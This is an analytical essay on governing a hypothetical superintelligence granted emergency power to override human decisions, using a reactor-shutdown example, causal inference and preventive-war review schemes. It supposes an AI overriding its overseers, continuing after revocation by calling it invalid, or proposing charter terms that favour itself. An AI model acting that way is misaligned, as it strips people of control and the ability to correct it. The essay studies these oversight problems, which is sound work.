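# Holding a superintelligence accountable for overriding humans when the averted catastrophe cannot be verified

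## Why a successful override leaves no proof that it was needed

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions at nearly every kind of thinking. No such system exists, but some researchers ask what powers people should give one. One candidate is an emergency power, under which the system would ordinarily leave decisions to people but would set one aside when it foresaw a catastrophe. Setting aside a human decision in this way is an override. The charter is the document in which people authorise overrides in advance and set conditions on them. The trigger is the condition that must hold before the system may act.

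Suppose a superintelligence overrides a human decision and no catastrophe happens. The override may have prevented one, or it may have done harm for no reason, and the world would look much the same either way. People who want to hold the system accountable then have to judge its conduct without knowing whether the override was needed.

Charters of this sort are still sketches. In one that Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, two oversight bodies in joint session must approve an emergency by a two-thirds majority. One "Warden", drawn at random from a sealed list, then has authority for exactly 72 hours. The list must include an AI if any AI has constitutional standing, and the Warden cannot rewrite the charter or extend the term. The trigger in this charter is a vote, but it could also be a number, such as an estimated probability of disaster.

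*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) defines a more general arrangement, "bounded superintelligent authority", without proposing that anyone adopt it. In this arrangement, a system far more capable than any human institution holds a role in government. A constitution confines the system to a stated field, such as monitoring threats to human survival, and human institutions keep full authority over everything else. They can also suspend, replace or dissolve the role, which requires their periodic renewal.

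The argument for granting such authority starts from the limits of existing institutions. Under the principle of subsidiarity, authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively, so a danger that no existing institution can handle is a reason to move authority upwards. Democracies already delegate for related reasons, such as when they leave monetary policy to central banks because elected politicians are always tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Anyone who judges institutions by their results could also hold that a demonstrably better decision-maker should decide, which Rost regards as the strongest case for AI in government.

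The objections are old ones from political philosophy. David Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if whoever holds that power treats them kindly. Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions, including accountability, and finds structural failures on four, even assuming the system is trying to fulfil its mandate.

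### The reactor case

A hypothetical example shows what a judge of an override would face. A charter allows a superintelligence to override the operators of nuclear reactors if there is at least a 5% chance, within a year, of an accident that kills 20,000 people. The system claims that the chance is 12% for reactors of one design, and it shuts down 40 of them for eight weeks. The resulting power outages kill 300 people, and no accident follows.

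If the system was right that the chance was 12%, and the shutdown removed the danger, the override saved 2,400 lives in expectation (12% of 20,000) and caused 300 deaths. If the real chance was 0.1%, the expected saving falls to 20 lives, and the system caused 300 deaths under a charter that gave it no permission to act. These are very different acts, yet both end with the reactors running again and nobody dead from radiation.

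What separates them is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the override not taken place. Nobody observed it, and nobody ever will.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a superintelligence overrides humans and prevents a catastrophe, many people would take the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against the system. Effective prevention tends to make the danger look as if it had been small, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer both eased after governments acted against their causes, but in 2022 the political commentator Matt Walsh took the fact that people no longer talked about them as a sign that they had never been worth worrying about.

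A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act in a way that stops it from coming true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) calls it the mirror image of the self-fulfilling kind. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, someone believes a thing, acts on the belief, and by acting makes it true. For example, depositors who think a bank is insolvent withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Biggs adds that at least some of those involved must get the causal order wrong, as the depositors do when they think they merely noticed that the bank was weak.

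Biggs leaves the suicidal version aside for lack of space, but his scheme easily extends to it. In the reactor case, the system's account is that the reactors were dangerous, it believed they were and shut them down, and the shutdown prevented an accident. The sceptic's account is that the reactors were safe, the system believed they were dangerous and shut them down, and there would have been no accident anyway. Both accounts include the same belief, the same shutdown and the same year without an accident, and they differ only in whether the reactors were dangerous at the start.

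The system's forecast was also conditional. It gave a 12% chance of an accident if the reactors kept running. The shutdown removed that condition, so a year without an accident neither contradicts nor confirms the forecast.

### The quiet year under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how little the quiet year is worth as evidence. The rule describes how a rational judge revises a belief when new evidence comes in. For two rival hypotheses it takes a simple form:

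odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 100 strongly supports the first hypothesis, 1/100 strongly supports the second, and 1 leaves the judge's view unchanged.

One hypothesis is that the risk of an accident with the reactors running was 12%, and another is that it was 0.1%. If the shutdown worked completely, "no accident" was certain under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Two judges who thought the system 90% and 10% likely to be right before the shutdown should therefore hold the same estimates a year later. The year without an accident gives them no reason to disagree less.

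The other possible histories show where the informative evidence would have been:

| What happens | Probability if the risk was 12% | Probability if the risk was 0.1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown removes all the risk; no accident | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Shutdown removes nine-tenths of the risk; no accident | 98.8% | 99.99% | 0.99 |
| Reactors keep running; no accident | 88% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
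| Reactors keep running; accident | 12% | 0.1% | 120 |

Only the last row, an accident with the reactors running, would provide strong evidence. It would multiply the odds in favour of the system's estimate by 120, but the override exists to prevent such an accident.

In the third row, the operators get their way and the year passes safely. A judge who began at even odds would then put the probability of the system's figure being right at about 47%. A 12% risk usually does not materialise, so a single safe year is poor evidence against it. The argument also does not assume that the shutdown worked, which is in dispute. A careful judge would barely change their view after a quiet year in any case, because the ratio would be 0.88 if the shutdown had no effect and between 0.88 and 1 if it worked in part.

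After a successful override, the absence of an accident is about as likely if the override was needed as if it was a false alarm, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1. A critic who cites the absence as proof of a false alarm wrongly treats that ratio as close to zero, and a defender who cites it as proof that the override worked wrongly treats it as very large.

"Needed" can mean that the risk was above the trigger, or that an accident really would have happened without the override. The probability of the latter, given that the override took place and no disaster followed, is called the probability of necessity. One can be true without the other. Even if the 12% figure was exactly right, the reactors would most likely have got through the year unharmed without the override.

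### Biased judges and missing evidence

The preparedness paradox and the likelihood ratio are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse because both leave a successful override without credit. The paradox is a bias that a better judge would avoid, while the likelihood ratio reflects a limit of the evidence that even a perfect judge would face.

The best-known evidence that people misjudge prevention comes from elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across the 3,141 US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money spent after a disaster. On average they did not respond to money spent on preparedness, although the paper estimates that each such dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*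 (2025) finds that incumbents gain from a disaster almost only when it strikes in the three months before an election. A disaster that does little harm because of good preparation earns little media attention or political credit.

It is less clear than it seems how much of this is bias. Healy and Malhotra focus on what voters did rather than why, but they list several mechanisms that could explain their result. One is shortsightedness, which is a failing in the voter. Another, which they call "counterfactual calculation", is not a failing, because citizens cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation.

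Other researchers doubt that voters are biased against prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, an article in the *Journal of Politics*, reports strong public support for it. Survey respondents still supported prevention after hearing counter-arguments and when it meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and election results also suggested support. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) present a formal model in which politicians have private information about their motives. Fully rational voters in the model know that their government spends too little on prevention, but they re-elect it anyway and would punish a government that spent more. So even a clear pattern of voters punishing prevention would not prove that they were irrational.

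All of this work concerns electorates and budgets. A trained panel hearing evidence about a single shutdown might well be less biased than an electorate, and rules of procedure could reduce its bias further, but it would still lack the evidence to tell whether the shutdown prevented a catastrophe.

Fishman and Klunover (2020) isolate that second problem in *To Act or not to Act?* by assuming that voters always apply Bayes' rule correctly. In their model, a politician faces a possible flood and decides whether to pay for protection. If she does nothing, everyone finds out whether the danger was real. If she acts, a floodgate may hold back the water completely, and then nobody can know whether a flood was coming. Sometimes a harmless amount leaks through and shows that the danger was real. The probability that acting hides the truth is written *y*.

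They then ask when a competent politician who knows the true risk and wants re-election will act, if voters judge only whether the policy looks right in hindsight. If she does nothing, she loses the election if the flood comes. If she acts, she loses only if the danger was unreal *and* the truth comes out. She therefore acts whenever the risk exceeds (1 − *y*)/(2 − *y*), where *y* is the probability that acting hides the truth. This threshold is 50% if the truth always comes out, about 9% if acting hides it nine times in ten, and zero if acting always hides it. In that last case, she acts on any risk, however small, and always wins.

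This reverses the preparedness paradox, which suggests that whoever prevents a disaster will get too little credit. In this model, a politician whose prevention works perfectly can never be caught acting without need, so being judged in hindsight gives her no reason to hold back. The result depends on the assumptions that the politician cares only about re-election and that voters give her the benefit of the doubt because they know competent politicians tend to act when the danger is high. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about approval in this way. But if one did, and its judges looked only at the aftermath, the 5% trigger in the reactor case would not restrain it.

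### What holding the system to account involves

A judge who cannot use the outcome has to look at the system's conduct. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the standard account of how institutions do this, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which then judges it. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The relationship runs through stages.

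First the actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure or an incident, explains and justifies it. In the reactor case, the system would have to show how it arrived at 12% and why it chose eight weeks. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct was legitimate. These two stages make up answerability. Next the forum passes judgement, which can be favourable. Finally, the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers this word to "sanctions" because it also covers bad publicity, a veto on later decisions and even rewards. Scholars dispute whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction.

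The definition excludes several things that often pass for accountability. A system that explains itself only when it chooses to does not qualify, because the actor must be obliged to give an account. Publishing everything is not enough either, because no particular body has to examine what is published. Bovens treats transparency of this kind as a precondition of accountability. Rost, who applies Bovens's scheme to a superintelligence, counts transparency as one of accountability's three components, alongside answerability and the ability to impose sanctions.

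A forum can complete these stages without knowing whether an accident was coming. It can demand reasons, test them and judge whether 12% was a defensible estimate. But it loses the check that outcomes normally provide. A legislature that doubts its central bank's explanations, by contrast, can still look at the inflation figures. Rost expects a superintelligence's interventions to alter events so much that comparing them with a credible counterfactual becomes extremely difficult.

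A human regulator who closed the same 40 reactors would also be unable to prove, after a quiet year, that the closures were needed. The forum would then rely on its own engineers to judge the regulator's reasons, but they would be less able to judge those of a system that outthinks them all. Rost argues that transparency, answerability and sanctions would then deteriorate together, because each relies on the forum's ability to assess the system's performance for itself.

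## What an after-the-fact review can and cannot establish

A forum that reviews an override will want to know whether it was needed. That sounds like one question, but anyone who says that the reactor shutdown was needed is making five claims:

1. The hazard existed.
2. The evidence that the system had at the time met the trigger.
3. The hazard would have become a disaster if the reactors had kept running.
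4. No milder act would have been enough.
5. The shutdown is what stopped the disaster.

Suppose the system acted because it thought the steel vessels around the reactor cores were cracked. Once the reactors are cold, inspectors can check whether this hazard existed by scanning the steel, cutting out samples and measuring how much strain the metal takes before it fails. Repairs could destroy the evidence, so inspectors have to examine the vessels first.

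Whether the evidence met the trigger depends on what the system knew when it acted. The forum needs the data the system had and the steps by which it arrived at 12%, and it can ask other engineers to redo the estimate from the same data. Inspectors may later find the steel sound or cracked, but neither finding would settle whether 12% was a reasonable estimate from that data.

Milder acts might have included closing 10 reactors instead of 40, running all 40 at lower pressure, or warning the operators and leaving the decision to them. The forum can check whether the system considered these options. Engineers can also test some of them afterward, for example by loading samples of the steel at the lower pressure to see whether the cracks grow. Such tests show how far a milder act would have reduced the risk, but they don't quite show that it would have been enough that year.

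The forum needs to know what the shutdown did to the hazard before crediting it with stopping a disaster. If the operators replaced the steel during the eight weeks, it is clear how the shutdown reduced the danger. If they restarted the same vessels at the same pressure, it is hard to see how eight weeks without power removed a danger spread over a year. Something else, such as a routine inspection due the following month, might also have stopped the accident without the shutdown, and maintenance schedules would show how likely that was.

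A review cannot confirm that the hazard would have become a disaster, because there is no accident to examine. Cracks, test results and maintenance schedules can help inspectors estimate how likely an accident was, but they do not show that it would have happened.

### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians describe this difficulty with the potential outcomes framework. In Holland's (1986) *Statistics and Causal Inference*, each unit of study, such as a patient or a plot of land, has two possible outcomes. Y_t is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment, and Y_c is the outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t − Y_c.

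In the reactor case, the unit is the group of 40 reactors in that year, and the treatment is the shutdown. Everyone saw that no accident happened with the shutdown (Y_t = 1). If an accident would have happened without it (Y_c = 0), the shutdown prevented that accident and its effect was 1. If there would have been no accident either way (Y_c = 1), the shutdown had no effect on whether an accident happened. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

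Holland describes two ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" assumes that a unit behaves the same way at different times. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on concludes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. In the statistical solution, researchers treat some units and not others, then compare the two groups' average outcomes. Both solutions depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and the statistical one gives the average effect across a population rather than the effect on any one member.

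Neither solution would help the forum much. Running the reactors again in their original condition would risk the disaster that the system claimed to have prevented. Disasters that kill 20,000 people are too rare to yield useful averages, and even a perfect average would not show what would have happened at these 40 reactors that year.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives a more ordinary example of what good averages can and cannot establish. Suppose Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial of people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who did not. Those figures are all she needs to make her decision. But if she takes the aspirin and recovers, they don't establish whether the aspirin cured her.

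The trial cannot establish whether aspirin cured Ann. Of every 100 people like her, 30 recover if they take aspirin and 12 recover if they don't. At most 12 of the 30 would have recovered anyway, so at least 18 of them, or 60%, owe their recovery to the aspirin. But all 30 may owe their recovery to it, if aspirin would have prevented recovery in the 12 who recover without it. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial would not narrow the range.

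### The probability of necessity

In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a formal definition of the probability of necessity, which in the reactor case is the chance that the shutdown really did prevent an accident. With *x* for the override, *y* for the absence of a disaster, and a prime for "not", he writes it as:

PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

The subscript x′ means "if there had been no override".

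Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out the tightest limits that data can place on this number. Their simplest result assumes exogeneity, which means that the decision to override is unrelated to how things would have gone with or without it. Under that assumption:

[P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For the reactor case, taking the system's 12% as correct, the limits are:

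| | Shutdown removes all the risk | 1% risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disaster with the shutdown, P(y\|x) | 100% | 99% |
| Chance of no disaster without it, P(y\|x′) | 88% | 88% |
| Lower limit on PN | 0.12 / 1.00 = 12% | 0.11 / 0.99 = 11.1% |
| Upper limit on PN | 0.12 / 1.00 = 12% | 0.12 / 0.99 = 12.1% |

If the shutdown removed all the risk, the limits meet, and the probability that it was needed is just the risk that existed beforehand.

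If some risk remains, the answer depends on its source. The lower figure applies if the remaining 1% consists of accidents that would have happened anyway, and the higher one applies if the shutdown itself causes them, for example through a fault during restart. The lower figure is exact if we assume that an override never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, which is called monotonicity. Dawid and colleagues point out that data cannot confirm monotonicity, because it concerns what would happen in the same case both with and without the override. This hardly matters in the reactor case, since the two figures are only a percentage point apart.

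Exogeneity matters much more. Someone who sees Ann take an aspirin may infer that her headache is bad and that she was therefore less likely to recover than the people in the trial. Ann already knows how bad it is, so she learns nothing new from her own decision. Likewise, the system has already allowed for whatever it saw in the reactors, but a forum that knows only the accident record of similar reactors may take the shutdown itself as a sign that these were worse than average. The strength of that sign depends on how good the system's judgement is, which is what the forum is trying to find out.

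Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how ignoring this can mislead. A man has died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, as did 14 of every 1,000 who were not. On those figures alone, the probability that the drug killed him seems to be 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

Among patients who chose for themselves, however, 2 in every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 non-users. Half the patients were non-users, so their deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is the entire death rate the experiment found without the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore have been among those who avoided it. The man took it, so the true probability that he would have lived without it is 100%.

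Reaching that answer required both sets of data. With only one set, and without assuming exogeneity, the limits run from 0% to 100%. To get the equivalent evidence for reactors, a forum would need an experiment that withheld shutdowns at random, which nobody would run.

Knowing more about how the danger works can narrow the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from Tian and Pearl's limits and tightens them with partial knowledge of what causes what. For the reactor forum, the most useful extra knowledge would come from the inspection.

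Suppose the system reached 12% by multiplying a 30% chance that the steel was cracked by a 40% chance that cracked steel would fail within the year. If the inspectors find cracks, the probability that the shutdown was needed rises from 12% to 40%. If they find sound steel, and cracks were the only danger, it falls to zero. An inspection could therefore show that the shutdown was unnecessary. Showing that it was necessary would be much harder, because the inspectors would have to find cracks so advanced that failure was almost certain.

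The result also depends on what "without the override" means. It could mean that the reactors kept running as usual, that the system closed them for four weeks instead of eight, or that it warned the operators, who then closed some reactors themselves. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, raise the same difficulty with the example of Juanita, who developed diabetes after taking 80mg of a drug daily for three years. Asking whether the drug caused her diabetes could mean comparing her history with one in which she took none, took 40mg, or stopped after two years.

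Philosophers usually say that the right comparison is with the possible world most similar to the real one. Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that both "most" and "similar" have structural problems. Dawid and Musio doubt that there is a general answer, and regard the choice of what to hold fixed between the real and imagined worlds as a matter of imagination rather than science. A forum could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing on the comparison before any override, but the comparison would still be a choice.

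### "Needed" and "justified"

Most overrides would be unnecessary even if the system followed its charter perfectly. In 100 cases like the reactor case, each with a true 12% risk that a shutdown removes completely, an average of 12 shutdowns would prevent an accident and 88 would prevent nothing. The 12 accidents would have killed 240,000 people, while the power outages from all 100 shutdowns would kill 30,000. A reviewer who concluded that any one of these shutdowns was probably unnecessary would be right, even though far more people would have died if the system had never acted.

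The charter allows the system to override humans once the risk of catastrophe reaches 5%, and an override at exactly that level has only about a 5% chance of having been needed. For most overrides to be needed, the risks that prompted them would typically have to exceed 50%. But a charter with a 50% threshold would forbid the system from acting on a 49% chance of 20,000 deaths.

An ordinary court might well judge the reactor shutdown wrongly. To decide whether one thing caused another, courts usually ask whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the first thing, and in civil cases the answer need only be more likely than not. Many courts treat an exposure that more than doubles the risk of a disease as meeting that standard. The shutdown raised the chance of a safe year from 88% to 100%, far less than double, and the upper limit on the probability of necessity is 12%. A court would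 therefore have to find, on the balance of probabilities, that the shutdown did not prevent an accident. It would be a mistake to conclude from that finding that the system should not have acted.

An override was *needed* if a disaster would have happened without it. It was *justified* if the risk, on the evidence then available, was high enough to meet the trigger, and if acting on that risk in that way was right. The 88 shutdowns that prevented nothing were justified but not needed, assuming that outage deaths on this scale were an acceptable harm. If a system shut down reactors for no good reason and some happened to be about to fail, those shutdowns would be needed but not justified, and a forum that praised the system for them would be rewarding luck.

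Dawid and Musio distinguish questions of decision, such as whether Juanita should take a drug, from questions of attribution, such as whether the drug caused her diabetes. Questions of decision are much easier to examine. To decide, Juanita needs only her chance of diabetes with the drug and without it, and she can estimate both from suitable data. Attribution is harder because it depends on what would have happened if she had not taken the drug, which nobody can observe.

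Whether the shutdown was needed is a question of attribution, while whether it was justified is a question of decision, even though the forum asks it late. To answer the second question, the forum has to use the information the system had in the week before the shutdown to compare the risk of running the reactors with the risk and cost of closing them. It can then ask whether the risk was really that high and whether acting on it was right. Both questions are hard, and estimating such a risk has its own problems, but the forum can examine evidence on both.

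The families of the 300 people who died in the outages will want to know whether the override saved anyone, and a forum that gives up on deciding whether it was needed can't tell them. Even if the system's estimate was exactly right, the forum can say only that there was a 12% chance that it did.

Deciding by probabilities can also be difficult because the forum may not have a single figure to work with. Dawid and colleagues end by sympathising with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8. A forum that asks whether an override was justified doesn't have to determine the probability of causation, but it could still face risk estimates that range from below the trigger to well above it.

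### Whether the counterfactual has a definite answer

If the world is deterministic, its state at one time fixes everything that happens later, so the reactors either would have had an accident or would not. It might then seem that a thorough enough review could find out which, and that a forum that settles for a 12% probability of an accident has failed to do so.

In Tian and Pearl's model, the outcome depends only on whether the override took place and on background conditions that are fixed but unknown. The probabilities describe uncertainty about those conditions. On this view, the 12% reflects people's uncertainty about the steel, the pumps and the operators, and there is still a definite answer about what would have happened without the override.

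To find that answer, the forum would have to know the exact condition of every weld, and every pump failure and operator mistake that would have happened in a year of running that never took place. Inspectors can recover some of the information about the welds, but none about the failures and mistakes. The system did not know the answer when it acted either. If it had known for certain, it would have forecast 0% or 100%. If it later claimed to have worked out that an accident was certain, the forum would have no accident to check this against and would have to judge the system's reasoning instead.

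The world may not be deterministic, in which case there may be no answer to what would have happened. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek considers a coin that is never tossed and whose fall would be a matter of real chance. He argues that it is false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. The same holds however uneven the chances are. Suppose the coin has a 99.9999% chance of landing heads. Anyone who concludes that it would land heads must say the same of every toss in a series of 100 million, and so conclude that it would never land tails, although about 100 tails are to be expected.

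If Hájek is right and reactor accidents are a matter of real chance, it is false that there would have been an accident and also false that there would not have been, so the system's defenders and critics are both mistaken. It can still be true that there would have been a 12% *chance* of an accident, which is what the trigger concerns. Dawid and Musio describe a version of the probability of causation that allows for real chance. In the reactor case, it is also 12% if the shutdown removed all the risk.

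Boylan notes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that few philosophers accept Hájek's conclusion, though he calls the argument for it simple and powerful. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) replies that there are basic facts about what would have happened, even where chance is involved. But he also holds that these facts are unobservable, so a forum that agreed with him would still have to rely on probabilities alone.

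## Terms to settle before any override is allowed

A forum that has only probabilities to work with must compare them with a trigger set in advance. In the reactor case, it would ask whether the risk had reached that trigger. Anyone who set the trigger after the shutdown would already know which figure suited them. The families of the 300 people who died would want it above 12%, and the system's defenders would want it below.

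Before any override, most people cannot tell whether it would protect or harm them. Someone voting on a charter might later live next to a cracked reactor, or might depend on a ventilator that stops in a power outage. A high trigger for overrides would endanger them in the first case and a low one in the second, so they have reason to choose a figure they could accept in either case.

A superintelligence might not share this ignorance. It might foresee coming dangers and how each wording would apply to them, and could propose terms that sounded neutral but favoured it. People would have to write the charter themselves and treat the system's advice as coming from an interested party.

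### A scheme for preventive war

Political theorists have studied a similar problem in war. A preventive war is an attack on a country to stop it from doing harm that is neither under way nor imminent. If the war succeeds, the harm never comes, and nobody can show that it would have come.

Buchanan and Keohane argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that preventive war can be justified only under rules that hold both its supporters and its opponents to account. Under their proposal, a state that wants to attack must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto the use of force, and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the war afterward.

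That body checks how accurate each side's earlier statements were and whether the force was proportionate. If it finds the war unjustified, the attackers pay compensation and lose much of their say over any territory they occupy. If it finds the war justified, the states that opposed it face the penalties. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, notes that states that stayed out could then have to pay for reconstruction or help enforce the peace.

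Existing law requires much less. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report to the Security Council immediately. But the state writes the report itself, and the article sets no criteria for it and no penalty for a bad one. In Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the impartial body writes the report and must address both the facts and whether the justification was reasonable.

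Whether a threat existed and whether there was good reason to believe it did are separate questions, much like whether an override was needed and whether it was justified. The paper suggests that the United States failed on both counts in Iraq. Nine months after the 2003 invasion, the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to believe it did. A government could also fail to show that a threat existed and still have had good reason to believe in it.

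A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane suggest escrow, in which the state hands over assets to a third party before it acts. The agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis in 1981 used escrow. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto the findings against it. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which need nine votes to pass, so the Council could agree in advance to treat decisions on the review's membership, report and penalties as procedural.

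Even a perfect review under this scheme could answer only some of the questions about a war. Inspectors who enter a defeated country can search for weapons, but they cannot find out whether its government would have used them. The scheme therefore judges statements and conduct, which people can examine.

### Consent from the people overridden

A charter is authorised by the people whose decisions the system may override, whereas a country attacked in a preventive war has agreed to nothing. Buchanan and Keohane's later proposal in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* is closer to a charter. A democratic government would choose a group of other states and authorise them in advance to intervene on its territory, for example if a military coup overthrew it. The contract would be with the country's people, and the government would act as their agent.

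The conditions for intervention have to be clear. A violent coup would count, but "creeping authoritarianism" would not, because observers could too easily disagree about whether it was happening. The intervening states must also give an independent body free access to the country afterward, so that it can compare what they did with what they had said beforehand and assess whether their account of the emergency was credible.

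A legitimate government could revoke its consent at any time, but the leaders of a coup could not. A charter needs a right of revocation too, but if it makes a similar exception for invalid revocations, a superintelligence could abuse it by claiming that the officials who revoked its authority had been deceived or threatened, and carrying on. Someone other than the superintelligence has to decide whether a revocation is valid, and the system has to stop while they decide.

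The later paper also drops the part of the 2004 scheme that let a state take its case to a coalition of democracies after failing to persuade the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane came to doubt this idea, partly because China and Russia would see such a coalition as a threat. Another reason for a charter to avoid a second forum is that a system that could try again after a refusal would look for the forum that was easiest to persuade.

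### Objections to the war scheme

Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) objects that a state does not become liable to attack merely because others expect it to be aggressive. In a related paper, *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, he compares this with criminal law, where courts can punish conspiracy or an attempted crime before any harm occurs, but only if the person has taken some step toward it.

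Buchanan and Keohane's reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), defends their view that an appropriate institutional process could justify preventive force. According to Banta, Buchanan later argued that a state can already be wrongfully imposing a grave risk on others even if the attack is far off.

Lee's objection is weaker in the case of the reactor operators, because nobody attacks them and, if the steel is cracked, they are already endangering others. It is stronger for the 300 people who died in the outages, since they had endangered nobody. The charter partly answers the objection for them, because they lived under terms their society had accepted. It does not answer it for people in a neighbouring country who lost power and never had a vote.

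Matthew Lister is more concerned with what can be known. In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011), he objects that Buchanan assumes institutions can establish how real a threat is and then asks what is still wrong with preventive war. He compares this to defending torture by imagining a suspect who certainly knows where a bomb is. A war's civilian deaths are nearly certain but its benefit is not, so he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to relax the old rules. He also expects a state that wants war to withhold some of what it knows.

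Buchanan replies that such critics assume today's incentives, which new institutions could change. Banta calls the debate a stalemate because nobody can test institutions that do not exist. Lister's objection applies more strongly to a superintelligence. States have their own intelligence services and can challenge each other's claims, but a forum might have only the system's evidence about the reactors. The forum would need its own sensors and inspectors from the start.

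Banta himself objects that the scheme pays too little attention to what happens after the war. He imagines a version of the 2003 invasion of Iraq that met the scheme's conditions, with strong evidence of weapons and an American promise to accept a review. One rule of thumb called for more than 500,000 troops to stabilise the country, and the United States never had even 200,000 there. But a plan to send 500,000 would have looked like conquest. In the actual war, an estimated half a million Iraqis died, mostly in the aftermath, and Banta doubts that the scheme would have prevented enough of this harm. The invader would keep most of its control over the occupation as long as the review confirmed the threat.

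This argument relies on an imagined history that nobody can check, and Iraq was so divided that it may be a poor guide to other cases. But a charter could easily repeat the omission. Being right about the steel would not entitle a system to decide when the reactors restart or which hospitals get power first.

It is also unclear why a powerful actor would accept these rules. Buchanan expects states to accept them because they want credibility and allies, which can be worth a lot of money. Countries other than the United States paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. The United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. Fabre, in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, wants states to submit to the review but doubts that the most powerful ones would agree.

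A superintelligence might need neither allies nor money, in which case its acceptance of the rules would have to come from how people built it. Losing money held in escrow might not deter it, but that money could still compensate the people it harmed.

Fabre also argues that states which refuse to authorise force should face the same review as those that use it. A forum could likewise examine why officials refused to allow an override. Penalising them would be riskier, because officials who feared a penalty might defer to the system, and their independent judgement is one of the few checks on it.

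### The clauses of a charter

A charter for the reactors might include these terms:

| Clause | What it settles | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What danger permits an override | At least a 5% chance, within a year, of an accident that kills 20,000 people, measured across all reactors of one design |
| Limit on harm | How much damage the override may do | Expected deaths from the override must be less than half the expected deaths it prevents |
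| Standard of proof | How sure the forum must be about the trigger | More likely than not, with the burden of proof on the system |
| Forum | Who judges, and who appoints and pays them | Judges and engineers appointed by the legislature, with their own budget and inspectors |
| Deadlines | When the system must account for itself | Notice within an hour, data within three days, full reasons within ten days |
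| Expiry | When the override ends | After two weeks, unless the legislature votes to renew it |
| Compensation | Who pays for the harm | The system's developer puts money in escrow before the charter takes effect |

A numerical trigger doesn't settle whether to count the reactors singly or together, or how much of the danger the system may remove. If the 12% risk is spread evenly and independently over the 40 reactors, each has only about a 0.3% chance of an accident, so the system could meet the 5% trigger only by counting them together. Closing 24 would bring the risk from the other 16 to just under 5%, so the charter also has to specify whether the system may remove all of the danger or only enough to get below the trigger. Cracks shared by the whole design would change these figures, but the charter would still have to settle both questions.

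The trigger also ignores the harm the override does. At exactly 5%, a shutdown that removed all the risk would save 1,000 lives in expectation, well above the 300 lost to the outages. If the outages were going to kill 1,500 people, the trigger alone would still permit the shutdown. The charter therefore needs a separate limit on harm, and Banta's objection suggests that this limit should also cover the aftermath.

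The trigger and the standard of proof are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. The trigger is a 5% chance of an accident, and the standard of proof is how sure the forum must be that the chance was at least that high. Suppose the forum thinks the real risk was equally likely to be 12% or 0.1%. The average is about 6%, which is above the trigger, but the forum is only 50% sure that the real risk was at least 5%.

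Using the average makes sense for someone deciding whether to act, but it rewards exaggeration. If the alternative is a 0.1% risk, a system that claims a 12% risk can bring the average above 5% only if the forum gives its claim more than about a 41% chance of being right. If it claims 60%, it needs only about 8%. Requiring the forum to find it more likely than not that the risk was above 5% removes this advantage, but the system would sometimes have to leave reactors running when closing them would save lives on average.

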